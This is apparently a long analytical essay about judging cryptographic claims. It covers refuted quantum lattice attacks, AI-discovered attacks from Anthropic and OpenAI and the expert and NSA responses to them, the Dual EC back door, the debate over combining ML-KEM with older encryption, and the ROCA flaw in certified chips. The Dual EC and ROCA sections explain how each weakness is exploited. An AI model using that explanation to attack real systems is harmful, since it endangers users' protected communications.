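In April 2024 Chen, of Tsinghua University, posted a preprint describing a quantum algorithm to solve LWE in polynomial time, which means that doubling the problem's size multiplies the work by no more than a constant. The best earlier methods took exponential time, in which adding a fixed amount to the size doubles the work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *That IACR preprint* that Chen's algorithm would estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a factor of about *n*^4.5, where *n* is the number of dimensions. That was not quite accurate enough to break the main lattice schemes, but their security would then have depended on nobody improving the factor a little.

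Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in Chen's quantum procedure. Finding it took eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024). The last of the procedure's nine steps, which was supposed to yield an equation about the secret, did not work. Chen agreed, knew of no repair, and gave up the claim.

Well-known cryptographers disagreed about what the episode meant. At a conference panel the next month, Gentry said he was more optimistic about lattice schemes because the error showed there was no viable attack. Adi Shamir said nobody yet knew whether the error could be fixed. Tal Rabin thought the eight days were a reason to test the new standards harder. Gentry also called the outcome a return to the status quo, which seems right, but that gives little reason for extra optimism. One failed attack adds only a little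 to the effort a scheme has survived, and the next attacker can still use the ideas in Chen's first eight steps.

Simon's draft, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, reached the same public archive on 3 August 2026. Simon, who works at Amazon Web Services, had invented a quantum algorithm in the 1990s that led directly to Peter Shor's method for breaking today's encryption, so specialists took the new claim seriously at once. The draft approached LWE indirectly, through the dihedral coset problem. In that problem, an attacker tries to find a hidden number *d* between 0 and *N* − 1. The attacker receives many samples, each with a random number *y*, called a label, and a quantum bit whose state depends on the product *dy*.

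In 2004 Oded Regev showed that a fast solution to this problem would give a fast quantum attack on lattices, and he outlined a way to solve it. The attacker adds up the labels in each of many subsets of the samples at once, in a quantum superposition, and measures every binary digit of the total except the top one. The resulting state contains the last binary digit of *d*, but it is entangled with a record of which samples went into the total. The attacker has to erase that record before reading the digit. Regev's way of erasing it requires a fast method for finding which numbers on a list add up to a given total, and nobody has one. Simon proposed another way to erase the record.

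Most of the checking took place on a public Discord server, and Simon joined in. The consultant Marin Ivezic kept a dated record in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Participants included Bernstein, Daniel Apon (formerly of NIST) and Elena Kirshanova, who had co-written a 2018 paper that Simon relied on. By 9 August they had found two faulty lemmas, intermediate results that the proof depended on. The proof of Lemma 3 treated certain quantities as independent when they were not. The proof of Lemma 4 replaced a sum that could be negative with one that could not, and so assumed the sign it needed to prove. If the true sign were negative, the algorithm could return the wrong digit every time, and repeating it would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

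Simon admitted the error in Lemma 3 and posted a new proof on 11 August. Apon answered the same night with a one-page counterexample. The algorithm might still have worked for reasons nobody had proved, and *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm* (2026) was an outside attempt to make its proofs rigorous.

By 15 August Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026), in *A Fourier-Label Information-Loss Barrier for Dihedral Coset Algorithms*, had shown that the algorithm itself cannot work. After an early step it never uses the labels again, and that step needs only about the top third of each label's binary digits. Their theorem limits what anyone can learn after throwing away the rest. With *m* samples, and only enough of each label kept to tell *K* values apart, an attacker's advantage over guessing the last digit of *d* is at most

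*m*√(*K*/*N*).

If *N* is 2ⁿ, keeping the top third of each label makes *K* equal to 2^(*n*/3), and the bound becomes *m* × 2^(−*n*/3). Simon's method needs on the order of *n*¹³ samples. For *n* = 3,000 that is about 2¹⁵⁰, so the attacker's advantage over random guessing is at most around 2⁻⁸⁵⁰. The advantage is this small because the digit shows up only in how different parts of the quantum state interfere, and the labels are needed to bring the right parts together. Discarding most of each label has nearly the same effect as measuring the record of samples, which destroys the interference.

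The theorem covers algorithms that follow Regev's outline and discard this much of the labels. Gupte and colleagues do not rule out a repair that falls outside the theorem, but say they know of none. They published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Ragavan had earlier helped Simon with part of the draft, so Simon had shown the work to someone who could refute it.

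Simon replied by adding a note about the impossibility result on 7 October and posting a revised paper the next day. Ivezic recorded on 11 October that the result had not been withdrawn. *Beyond LWE*, also from October 2026, concludes that no better analysis can save the algorithm as Gupte and colleagues formalised it. To rescue the approach, Simon would have to show that the algorithm uses more of the labels than they thought, or change it so that it does. No one yet knows whether some other algorithm can solve the problem quickly.

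The disagreement over Lemma 3 taught people something because the lemma was precise enough to be shown false, anyone could read both sides, and Apon could point to the place where it failed. After that, neither Simon's fame nor Apon's credentials mattered. In the panel's disagreement about Chen, by contrast, Gentry expressed optimism but made no specific claim that Rabin could show to be wrong.

Luo's claim was also precise and public, but it remains unsettled. In a series of preprints in April and May 2026, Luo tried to reduce ML-KEM's problem to one about simpler lattices with a single block, where quantum computers already have a partial advantage. The best earlier quantum method for those lattices finds a vector that may be longer than the shortest one by a factor of roughly *e* to the power √*n*. Luo claimed to replace √*n* with about √(log *n*). Ignoring the constants these formulas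 leave out, this would lower the factor at *n* = 256 from nearly nine million to about ten. *Module Lattice Security (Part IV)* (Luo, 2026) combined these steps into a claimed polynomial-time quantum attack on ML-KEM.

No expert seems to have published a confirmation of Luo's proof or pointed out in print a step that fails, but specialists do not treat the result as established. In November, Anthropic presented a type of algorithm slower than the one Luo claims as faster than every known method for some of these problems, and the cryptographers who reviewed it did not object that Luo had already done better. This is weak evidence against Luo's proof, because they may not have read it. Checking a long argument takes a specialist weeks, and specialists are much more willing to do that for a famous author like Simon.

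### Faster for enormous keys, useless for real ones

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers with results found by an unreleased Claude model. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, including some versions of the problem underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic had shown the results on 16 November to several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). This panel of 21 researchers assesses new attacks and advises on how to disclose them. It published an initial assessment on the day the papers were released. Apart from the panel's own page, the fullest account of that assessment is in IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026).

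The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like 2 raised to some power of log *n*. For large enough *n*, this is slower than any polynomial algorithm but much faster than an exponential one. Such an algorithm can be faster than the old attack for enormous keys and still be useless against real ones, as in an invented example where the old attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)⁴.

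| Size *n* | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^4,096 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^20,736 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^65,536 |
| 262,144 | 2^131,072 | 2^104,976 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^524,288 | 2^160,000 |

The new attack becomes faster than the old one at some *n* below 262,144, which is about a thousand times the size of ML-KEM's blocks. At *n* = 262,144, both attacks take more than 2^80,000 steps, so neither is useful to an attacker. Mathematicians would still be right to call the new attack faster, because its number of steps grows more slowly with *n*, but that comparison ignores every size at which anyone would use the scheme.

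The real attack is similar. By CIRG's estimate, even 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. If every atom in the observable universe had carried out a billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would be only about 2^354. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2^1000 as the number of quantum bits the attack needs, but that figure appears to refer to operations. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026) puts the number at billions of reliable quantum bits, while the largest machines today have a few thousand error-prone ones.

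The attack also gains little from the way the standards scale. Its advantage appears as the blocks get larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding more blocks, each still of size 256. CIRG did conclude that if the schemes were scaled up by enlarging the blocks instead, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed.

Another recent result shows how little a growth rate may reveal about a real key. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives an attack on problems like ML-KEM's whose time and memory are both

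2^((1/2 + o(1)) *n* / ln ln *n*).

Here *n* is the count of all the secret numbers (512 for ML-KEM-512), and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Without o(1), the exponent would be about 0.27*n* at *n* = 512, 0.19*n* at a million, and 0.1*n* only at around 10⁶⁴. The attack is "subexponential" because the exponent keeps falling as a fraction of *n*, though very slowly. Since o(1) could be large at *n* = 512, the formula does not give the amount of computation needed to attack ML-KEM-512.

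### What the Lean proofs left to judgement

Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic released Lean versions of its main claims with the papers. These show that the theorems follow from their stated definitions and assumptions. Lean would have rejected a proof containing a mistake like the one in Chen's ninth step or Simon's Lemma 3. A reader still has to confirm that each Lean statement means the same as the one in the paper, but this is much less work than checking every line of the argument.

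Lean can check that a theorem's proof is correct, but not what the theorem means for encryption. Knodel (2026) makes this point about the Anthropic papers in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), a smaller result from the same month, is an example. It solves a relative of Simon's problem, and ChatGPT found the main idea. But the algorithm needs more clean samples than anyone knows how to produce from LWE, so it is not an attack on standard LWE, even if its proof is correct.

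The cost of Anthropic's attack at real sizes was the easiest of the remaining questions, because even an error of a few hundred in the exponent would not have changed the answer. However, the people who answered it had an interest in the matter. The panel members listed in IT之家's *松口气* (2026) include several who have built careers on lattice encryption, among them Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic also chose the first readers, although CIRG describes itself as independent of the company. But the panel also included people known for breaking schemes, such as Nadia Heninger and Phong Nguyen, and the published papers let anyone dispute the estimate. According to Thoughtworks, researchers at the internet company Cloudflare did their own analysis and concluded that the attack would need more resources than exist in our galaxy. Britain's cybersecurity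 agency and NIST reached similar conclusions within days, but they may have relied partly on CIRG, so their agreement adds less evidence.

CIRG expects improvements to Anthropic's attack soon, but does not know whether they will ever make the real standards easier to break. Bernstein had offered a precedent while checking Simon's draft. The first proven polynomial-time test for whether a number is prime had an exponent of 12, which later work cut to 10.5 and then to 6. But the running time of Anthropic's attack is two to a power of over 1,000, and making it a trillion times faster would lower that power by only about 40, though an improvement of roughly that size was enough to finish HAWK. Breaking the standards this way would therefore take a new idea, not just ordinary refinements, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.

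Anthropic became less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the company called its result "a limited signal" that someone might find weaknesses in them later. Its other three papers made it more confident in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use. Simon's claim would have led to nearly the opposite advice. It applied most directly to plain LWE, so it threatened FrodoKEM, the unstructured scheme that cautious agencies recommend as a fallback. Anyone who switched schemes in August, before the experts finished checking, would have moved away from the type of lattice that looked safer in November.

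The panel advised users to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer much smaller than this attack requires could break the older methods. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, building systems in which one scheme can quickly replace another, and using hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. Many organisations combine ML-KEM with an older method, so that an attacker must break both. Ivezic points out that this helps if someone breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, but that anyone with a machine that could run Simon's or Anthropic's attack could also use it to break the older method. Protection against that attacker has to come from a second post-quantum scheme that does not use lattices.

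CIRG also asked AI labs to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each attempt. Such a record would help outsiders judge Anthropic's statement that it tried and failed to extend its attack to widely used systems.

### Two weeks of private review

During those two weeks, rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption in everyday use. Researchers began to hear of the finding around a workshop at MIT in mid-November. On the 26th *Nature* published a story about a possible breakthrough, and a day later Aaronson wrote that one was coming but would not endanger deployed systems. On Sunday the 29th Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's new website, which promised a statement about an unspecified incident. Weis then said the post was not an announcement. By then, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Anthropic’s Infeasible Attack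 Is No Reason to Delay Quantum-Resistant Encryption* recounts, people online were claiming that AI labs could break RSA-2048, an older method that Anthropic's papers do not address.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, publicly reassured holders of Bitcoin and Ethereum on Monday. The next day Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to outsiders. Experts quoted in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) said the lack of information had caused needless panic online and in boardrooms. Two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing hours before the papers came out, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The harm may outlast the rumours, because boards that remember only that AI "cracked" the new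 encryption have an excuse to put off adopting it.

There was still a good case for letting outside experts see the papers first. If the reviewers had found a practical version of the attack, early publication would have given it to everyone before users could respond. The review also gave readers an independent estimate of how much computation the attack would take, along with the theorem. Simon's readers had no such estimate, and Ivezic found several early commentaries that put 768 into Simon's *n*¹³ and reported the result as the computation needed to break ML-KEM-768, although Simon's *n* is unrelated to the 768 in that name.

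Most of the alarm arose because people knew there was a finding but didn't know what it was. Once the rumours had started, Anthropic could have said that the results did not affect any system in use, without helping attackers. But if a lab always says this about harmless findings, its silence about another finding suggests that one is dangerous. The lab could avoid this by also keeping the review secret, but that becomes difficult when 21 well-known cryptographers launch a website. Here the uncertainty lasted only a few days, until anyone could read the papers. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, US agencies acknowledged on 2 December that recent discoveries by AI companies have implications for the security of encryption in use today, but saw no immediate or widespread threat.

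## Dual EC and later disputes: relying on an agency that keeps secrets

Anyone can read and dispute Anthropic's lattice papers, but the discoveries behind the US National Security Agency's official warning of 2 December 2026 are secret. The agency (NSA) protects American government communications and also breaks into other people's. Whether outsiders should believe it depends partly on its record, the worst part of which is a random-number generator called Dual EC.

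### The hidden number in Dual EC

Encryption keys are random numbers, so an attacker who can predict a computer's random numbers can get its keys without breaking any cipher. Computers use a program called a generator to stretch a short random starting value into a long stream. In the early 2000s the NSA proposed Dual EC as a standard generator. The security company RSA made it the default in its BSAFE toolkit in 2004. In 2006 NIST approved it as one of four generators, although it was about a thousand times slower than the others.

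Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve. Adding a point *P* to itself *s* times gives a point written *sP*. Computing *sP* from *s* is quick, but cryptographers believed nobody could feasibly find *s* from *P* and *sP*. The standard specifies two points, *P* and *Q*, and the generator keeps a secret number *s*. In each round it outputs the horizontal coordinate of *sQ* without the first 16 of its 256 bits, then replaces *s* with the horizontal coordinate of *sP*.

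Suppose an eavesdropper knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. After seeing one output, the eavesdropper tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, which gives a list of candidates for *sQ*. Multiplying the right candidate by *d* gives

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

and the horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret number. The start of the next output shows which candidate was right. From then on the eavesdropper can compute everything the generator will produce.

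Finding *d* from the two points is computationally infeasible, but whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first and calculated one point from the other. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this in a short conference talk in August 2007. They showed that someone who knew *d* would need only 32 bytes of output to predict the rest, and took care not to accuse anyone of knowing it.

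People working on the standard had seen the problem earlier. In 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where *Q* came from. According to emails that NIST later released, a colleague replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had vetoed a more open way of producing it. The designers could have hashed a well-known phrase and turned the result into a point, so that nobody would know *d*. NIST did add instructions for users to make their own points, but products had to use the published ones to get government certification.

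Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 convinced most cryptographers that the NSA had planted the weakness. According to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default, and RSA denied ever trying to weaken its products. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's research director, called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting Dual EC after the 2007 talk, but he did not admit to a back door.

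Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knew *d*. Researchers could only show that the attack worked in real products after substituting their own points, for which they knew *d*. Someone apparently made the same kind of substitution in firewalls from the network company Juniper, which used Dual EC with its own *Q*. In 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code, and researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced its *Q* in 2012, which would have let the intruder read customers' protected traffic.

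NIST's advisory board asked seven outside experts how this had happened. One of them, Edward Felten, concluded that either of two clear warning signs should have made NIST drop Dual EC, but that NIST had deferred to the NSA both times. In 2014 the board recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers. It said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. The House went further in 2015, voting 383 to 43 to stop NIST from spending money on consulting the NSA or the CIA "to alter cryptographic or computer standards", but the final bill left the ban out.

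### What a ban would have cost

People who argue for letting the NSA give advice usually cite the history of DES, the US encryption standard from 1977. IBM designed the cipher, and NIST's predecessor sent it to the NSA for review. The cipher came back with its key shortened to 56 bits. Nobody would say how the designers had chosen the eight tables that do most of the scrambling, and critics suspected a back door.

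In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. The attack broke several other ciphers, but DES resisted it well, far better than it would have with randomly chosen tables. Don Coppersmith of IBM explained why in 1994. The design team knew about the attack in 1974 and built the tables to resist it. After talks with the NSA, the team kept this secret because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack.

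The NSA may not deserve all the credit that the usual version of the story gives it. An internal history that the agency later declassified says it helped strengthen the tables, but some of IBM's designers insisted that they had done the work themselves. The same history says the NSA had pressed for an even shorter key, of 48 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in under three days by trying keys one after another.

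The NSA's credit for SHA-1 is undisputed. In 1993 the government published SHA, a hash function that the NSA had designed. Two years later the NSA replaced it with SHA-1, which added one small operation, and said only that this corrected a flaw. In 1998 two French cryptographers published an attack that worked on SHA but not on SHA-1.

With DES, SHA-1 and Dual EC, the public was asked to accept an unexplained choice by the NSA. The choices in DES and SHA-1 made those designs stronger. An outsider could still have distinguished the cases to some extent. The DES designers had an innocent reason for silence, because justifying their tables would have revealed a powerful attack. The designers of Dual EC could have removed all suspicion about *Q* by deriving it from a public phrase, without revealing anything.

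The NSA's interests support the same conclusion. Foreign agencies could have discovered differential cryptanalysis or the flaw in SHA, so leaving those weaknesses in place would have endangered American secrets too. By contrast, only someone who knew *d* could exploit Dual EC, and in the 1970s only a very rich attacker could search through 56-bit keys. The NSA therefore has much more reason to repair a weakness that its rivals might find than one that it expects only itself to be able to exploit.

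### ML-KEM alone or combined with older encryption

Most web browsers combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method called X25519. The browser and the server agree on one secret with each method, then mix the two secrets into a single key. Members of the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, disagree about whether to approve ML-KEM on its own for TLS, the protocol that protects web connections.

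Bernstein argued against this on the cr.yp.to blog in June 2026, in reply to a supporter's comment from the day before. The supporter claimed that no known attack exploits the block structure of ML-KEM, at its real sizes, to do better than general attacks on lattices. The supporter also said there is a proof that breaking random examples of the underlying problem is as hard as solving the hardest examples of a related one, and that RSA and elliptic curves never had such a proof.

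Bernstein replied that a paper from February 2026 does exploit the structure, though it only slightly reduces the computation the attack needs. General attacks also keep improving. In 2010 researchers estimated that breaking a 256-dimensional lattice scheme would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations, and a long series of small improvements has since brought the number far below that. The proof covers much larger schemes than anyone uses. ML-KEM's largest version has 1,024 dimensions, while the best complete proof, for a simpler scheme, needs well over 10,000. Elliptic curves have a more efficient proof of this kind.

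Bernstein's most practical argument is that if a software bug exposes the ML-KEM secret, the elliptic-curve secret still protects the message. He compares using both to wearing a seatbelt. ML-KEM's reference code has needed three rounds of emergency repairs because attackers could learn secrets from how long it took to run, and most other ML-KEM libraries have needed repairs too.

Supporters of ML-KEM alone reply that a second method means more code, more settings to get wrong, and another migration when the older part is removed. The NSA takes this view in its published guidance for national security systems. It is confident in ML-KEM and does not require a combination, though it allows one where products need it to interoperate. The worry about complexity is reasonable, but the overhead is small. An X25519 public key is 32 bytes, while a key for ML-KEM-768, the version browsers usually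 combine it with, is 1,184.

Dual EC has led some people to suspect that the NSA prefers ML-KEM alone because it can break it, but this seems unlikely. Each ML-KEM key comes with its own large table of numbers, which both computers derive from a random seed with a public hash function, so there is no fixed *Q* that anyone could have chosen in advance. Chinese cryptographers could also find any mathematical weakness, and the NSA has told the operators of America's most secret networks to rely on ML-KEM. One can agree with Bernstein without suspecting the NSA, because a combined scheme also protects against weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

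Most people who can judge this dispute have a stake in it, one of the things Goldman told laypeople to look for. Bernstein invented the curve used in X25519 and helped design several of ML-KEM's rivals, and ML-KEM's own designers want it to succeed. These interests matter less because the arguments are public and other cryptographers can check them.

### The warning of 2 December

In its December warning, the NSA told everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum encryption. It reported that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", which it described as a significant threat. On the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office told the general public in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread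 threat".

Both statements can be true if the danger is immediate for only a few targets. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had not been told what the discoveries were, but it assumed that a well-funded state might now be able to break at least one widely used system. IBTimes UK's *Yes, It's a Big Deal* reported that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread, a more reassuring account than the agencies' own.

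Companies that had been briefed sounded more alarmed but gave few details. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that Cloudflare had been "briefed on something" and called it a big deal. He advised people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. In Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, Prince adds that "we're not doomed" and that there is still time before anyone releases the techniques.

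On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, were absent from NIST's post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods.

Outsiders had meanwhile been studying the NSA's technical advice for clues. The advice listed unapproved methods for operators to look for, including every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The list did not include RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that the smaller 256-bit curves, including P-256 and the one in X25519, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda reasoned that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies had not mentioned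 any major advance in quantum hardware.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, draws a weaker conclusion from the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance already called for P-384 and for RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the agency would probably have published much the same list without any new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually approves only one method of each kind, so omitting a method does not mean it is insecure. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the agency did not call any of the listed methods broken.

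Hurst is right about the list, because a clue is weak evidence if it would probably have appeared anyway. The NSA's exceptions to its usual advice are more informative. It allowed 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems, but made no similar exception for P-256. By the usual estimates, breaking P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ operations and breaking 2,048-bit RSA only about 2¹¹², so an agency that still believed those estimates would have had more reason to make an exception for P-256. The NSA may just have been thinking of old equipment that can't use anything else, but the different treatment does favour Valsorda's reading.

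The NSA also explicitly allowed operators to combine ML-KEM with X25519. Valsorda takes this as a sign that the agency's earlier objection really was about simplicity. But if Valsorda is right that X25519 is weak, we can infer very little about the NSA's motives from the permission, because an agency that could break both algorithms would lose nothing by letting people combine them.

*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, reports that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256. Their decision somewhat supports Valsorda's conclusion, but Mozilla was working from the same public hints as everyone else. Nadim Kobeissi, quoted by Cybernews, still called the breaking of 256-bit curves a hypothesis.

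Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, goes much further, suspecting that when the NSA dropped P-256 from its list of approved methods in 2015, it already knew of an expensive attack and kept it secret for surveillance. The date fits, but the agency may simply have wanted larger keys for secrets that must last for decades. If a practical attack on P-256 does exist, anyone who had it could compute *d* for Dual EC's standard points, which lie on that curve, and use the NSA's back door. Finding *d* still would not show that the NSA had known it, because such a number exists for any two points on the curve.

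It is therefore reasonable to believe that Anthropic and OpenAI found a real mathematical weakness, which probably affects 256-bit curves. The cost of an attack is unknown. Freedom Bunker cites an Axios report that the labs have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

### When the best-informed people have a stake

Everyone known to have the details has an interest in how the public reacts. The NSA may want Americans to be safer, but it may also want to keep a new attack for its own use. A discovery like this is good advertising for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks. Since none of them has published the evidence, outsiders can't set these interests aside and judge the argument itself, as they can with Bernstein's.

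They can look at what the briefed companies are spending, because acting on a warning costs more than issuing one. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Cloudflare moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. This is good evidence that the companies believe the threat is real, although most of them may be relying on the same few disclosures.

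The labs could offer better evidence without publishing their methods. For example, outsiders could choose random points on a curve somewhat smaller than P-256, and a lab could publish the hidden numbers that relate them. Anybody could check the answers in seconds, and solving a few sizes would give some idea of how hard P-256 would be to attack. It would also show rival states that the attack works and roughly how well, and a lab might refuse for that reason alone.

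Outsiders may soon have even less information. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused research of this kind at the NSA's request. The agency is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and whether to require that it see significant findings first. These requirements might keep a dangerous attack from spreading. They would also let the agency with the strongest interest in some weaknesses decide whether anyone else hears about them, and the experts best placed to contradict it would need its permission to do the work. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals will become formal rules.

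### Acting without the evidence

A company can reasonably act on the December warning even if it thinks the warning is probably exaggerated. Suppose it has to replace its encryption by 2031 anyway, and doing so in 2027 would cost an extra $100,000. If exposure of the messages it sends between those dates would cost $5 million, hurrying is worthwhile if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing that loss. Waiting is riskier for secrets that must last, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them later. For a company whose messages lose their value within a week, the same calculation may favour the ordinary schedule. Hurst reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency gave similar advice, keeping its existing deadline of 1 January 2031 for the most important work and recommending a measured approach for most users.

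This calculation assumes that the recommended change does no harm if the adviser is wrong or dishonest. That was not true of Dual EC, since anyone who switched to it on the NSA's advice became less secure if the NSA knew *d*. It is true of adding ML-KEM to X25519. ML-KEM protects the messages if the warning is true, and X25519 still protects them if the warning is false and ML-KEM turns out to be weak. A user can therefore follow most of the NSA's advice without deciding whether to believe the agency. Replacing X25519 with ML-KEM alone removes X25519's protection, so it requires more trust in the NSA and in lattices.

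Digital signatures are harder, because a computer that accepts either an old signature or a new one is only as safe as the weaker of the two. As Hurst explains, an attacker who can forge certificates under an old root, the master key used to certify all the others, can fool every device that still trusts that root, even if the device also trusts a new one. The owner has to remove the old root, and any device that cannot be updated will stop working. A system can instead require both signatures. Valsorda recommends keys of this type for logging in to remote computers, but both ends need new software first.

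The Ethereum cryptocurrency cannot make an easy, reversible change either. The computers that approve its transactions sign with elliptic curves, and thousands of independent operators would have to change together. Its co-founder Vitalik Buterin called that cryptography "no longer comfortably safe", but complained of having to make the decision based on "whisper networks". He wrote that until Ethereum changes, its security depends on trusting that the labs are not hiding attacks.

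## Certified security chips that passed evaluation with a flaw inside

The makers of the security chips in passports, bank cards and login keys usually keep their designs secret, so buyers cannot inspect them. An independent laboratory examines the design instead, and buyers see only the result. Two of the best-known flaws in such chips, ROCA and EUCLEAK, were in software from the German company Infineon. Evaluators missed both flaws, and they missed EUCLEAK in about 80 evaluations.

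### How a chip gets its certificate

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products, and more than thirty countries recognise its certificates. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes the certification process. The maker writes a security target, which describes the threats to the product (the threat model) and the defences against them. The security target can be based on a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one kind of product. The maker then pays an accredited laboratory, usually a private company, to examine the design, test the product and try to attack it. A national agency, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

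Advertisements usually mention the evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which mainly reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the design and how carefully the maker developed it. A separate grade, AVA_VAN, from 1 to 5, reflects how strong an attacker the product should resist. Evaluators score each attack they can think of, giving points for the time, skill, equipment, access and inside knowledge it needs. A chip earns the top grade only if every attack that works scores as too demanding for even an expert, well-equipped attacker.

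BSI states on a recent Infineon certificate that an approved laboratory evaluated the chip "for conformance to the Common Criteria". The certificate applies to particular versions of the chip and its software, when used as the maker's guidance requires. It is not a warranty, and BSI's reports usually add that the evaluation did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms.

Under the heading "Certified is not Secure", Ansper and Buldas (2017), in *Attacks against RSA and its Implementations*, told an Estonian audience that certification only confirms that a maker implemented certain functions according to the specification. Certification would then be evidence of compliance with written requirements, but not of resistance to attack. This is a little unfair to the Common Criteria, because a high AVA_VAN grade requires the laboratory to attack the product. But the laboratory can report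 only that its own people failed to break the product in the time they had. Any checklist has a similar limit, including RAND's list of controls for AI labs, because an organisation can meet every requirement and still lose to an attack that nobody listed.

### ROCA: primes from too small a pool

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the primes can compute the private key. A chip should choose the primes at random from a very large range. This is slow on a small processor, so Infineon's software used a shortcut that produced only primes of a special form. For 512-bit keys, the smallest size studied, this reduced the possible values for each prime from about 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁹⁹. The special form also revealed enough about each prime for attackers to work out the rest with a method from 1996.

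Nemec, Sys and colleagues found the flaw without seeing any of Infineon's code, as they describe in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). The team, based mainly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, had collected large numbers of keys from smart cards and noticed that Infineon's were not random. Dividing a normal RSA key by 11 can leave any remainder from 1 to 10, but an Infineon key always left 1 or 10. The flaw had survived for at least five years, since 2012 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published how many evaluations missed it, but Bernstein and Lange, in *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017), point to several German and French certifications of products that contained the software.

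An attacker needed only the public key, not the card itself. The team's web page, *ROCA* (2017), estimates that renting enough computing power would cost $40 to $80 to break a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 to break a 2,048-bit key.

The flaw affected about 800,000 Estonian identity cards, which used 2,048-bit keys. More than half the population held these cards and used them to sign documents and vote online. Officials quoted in RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* at first saw no reason to suspend the cards' digital credentials, but in early November officials suspended the credentials on 760,000 cards. A month later, about 330,000 cards had received a software update that avoided the flaw, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

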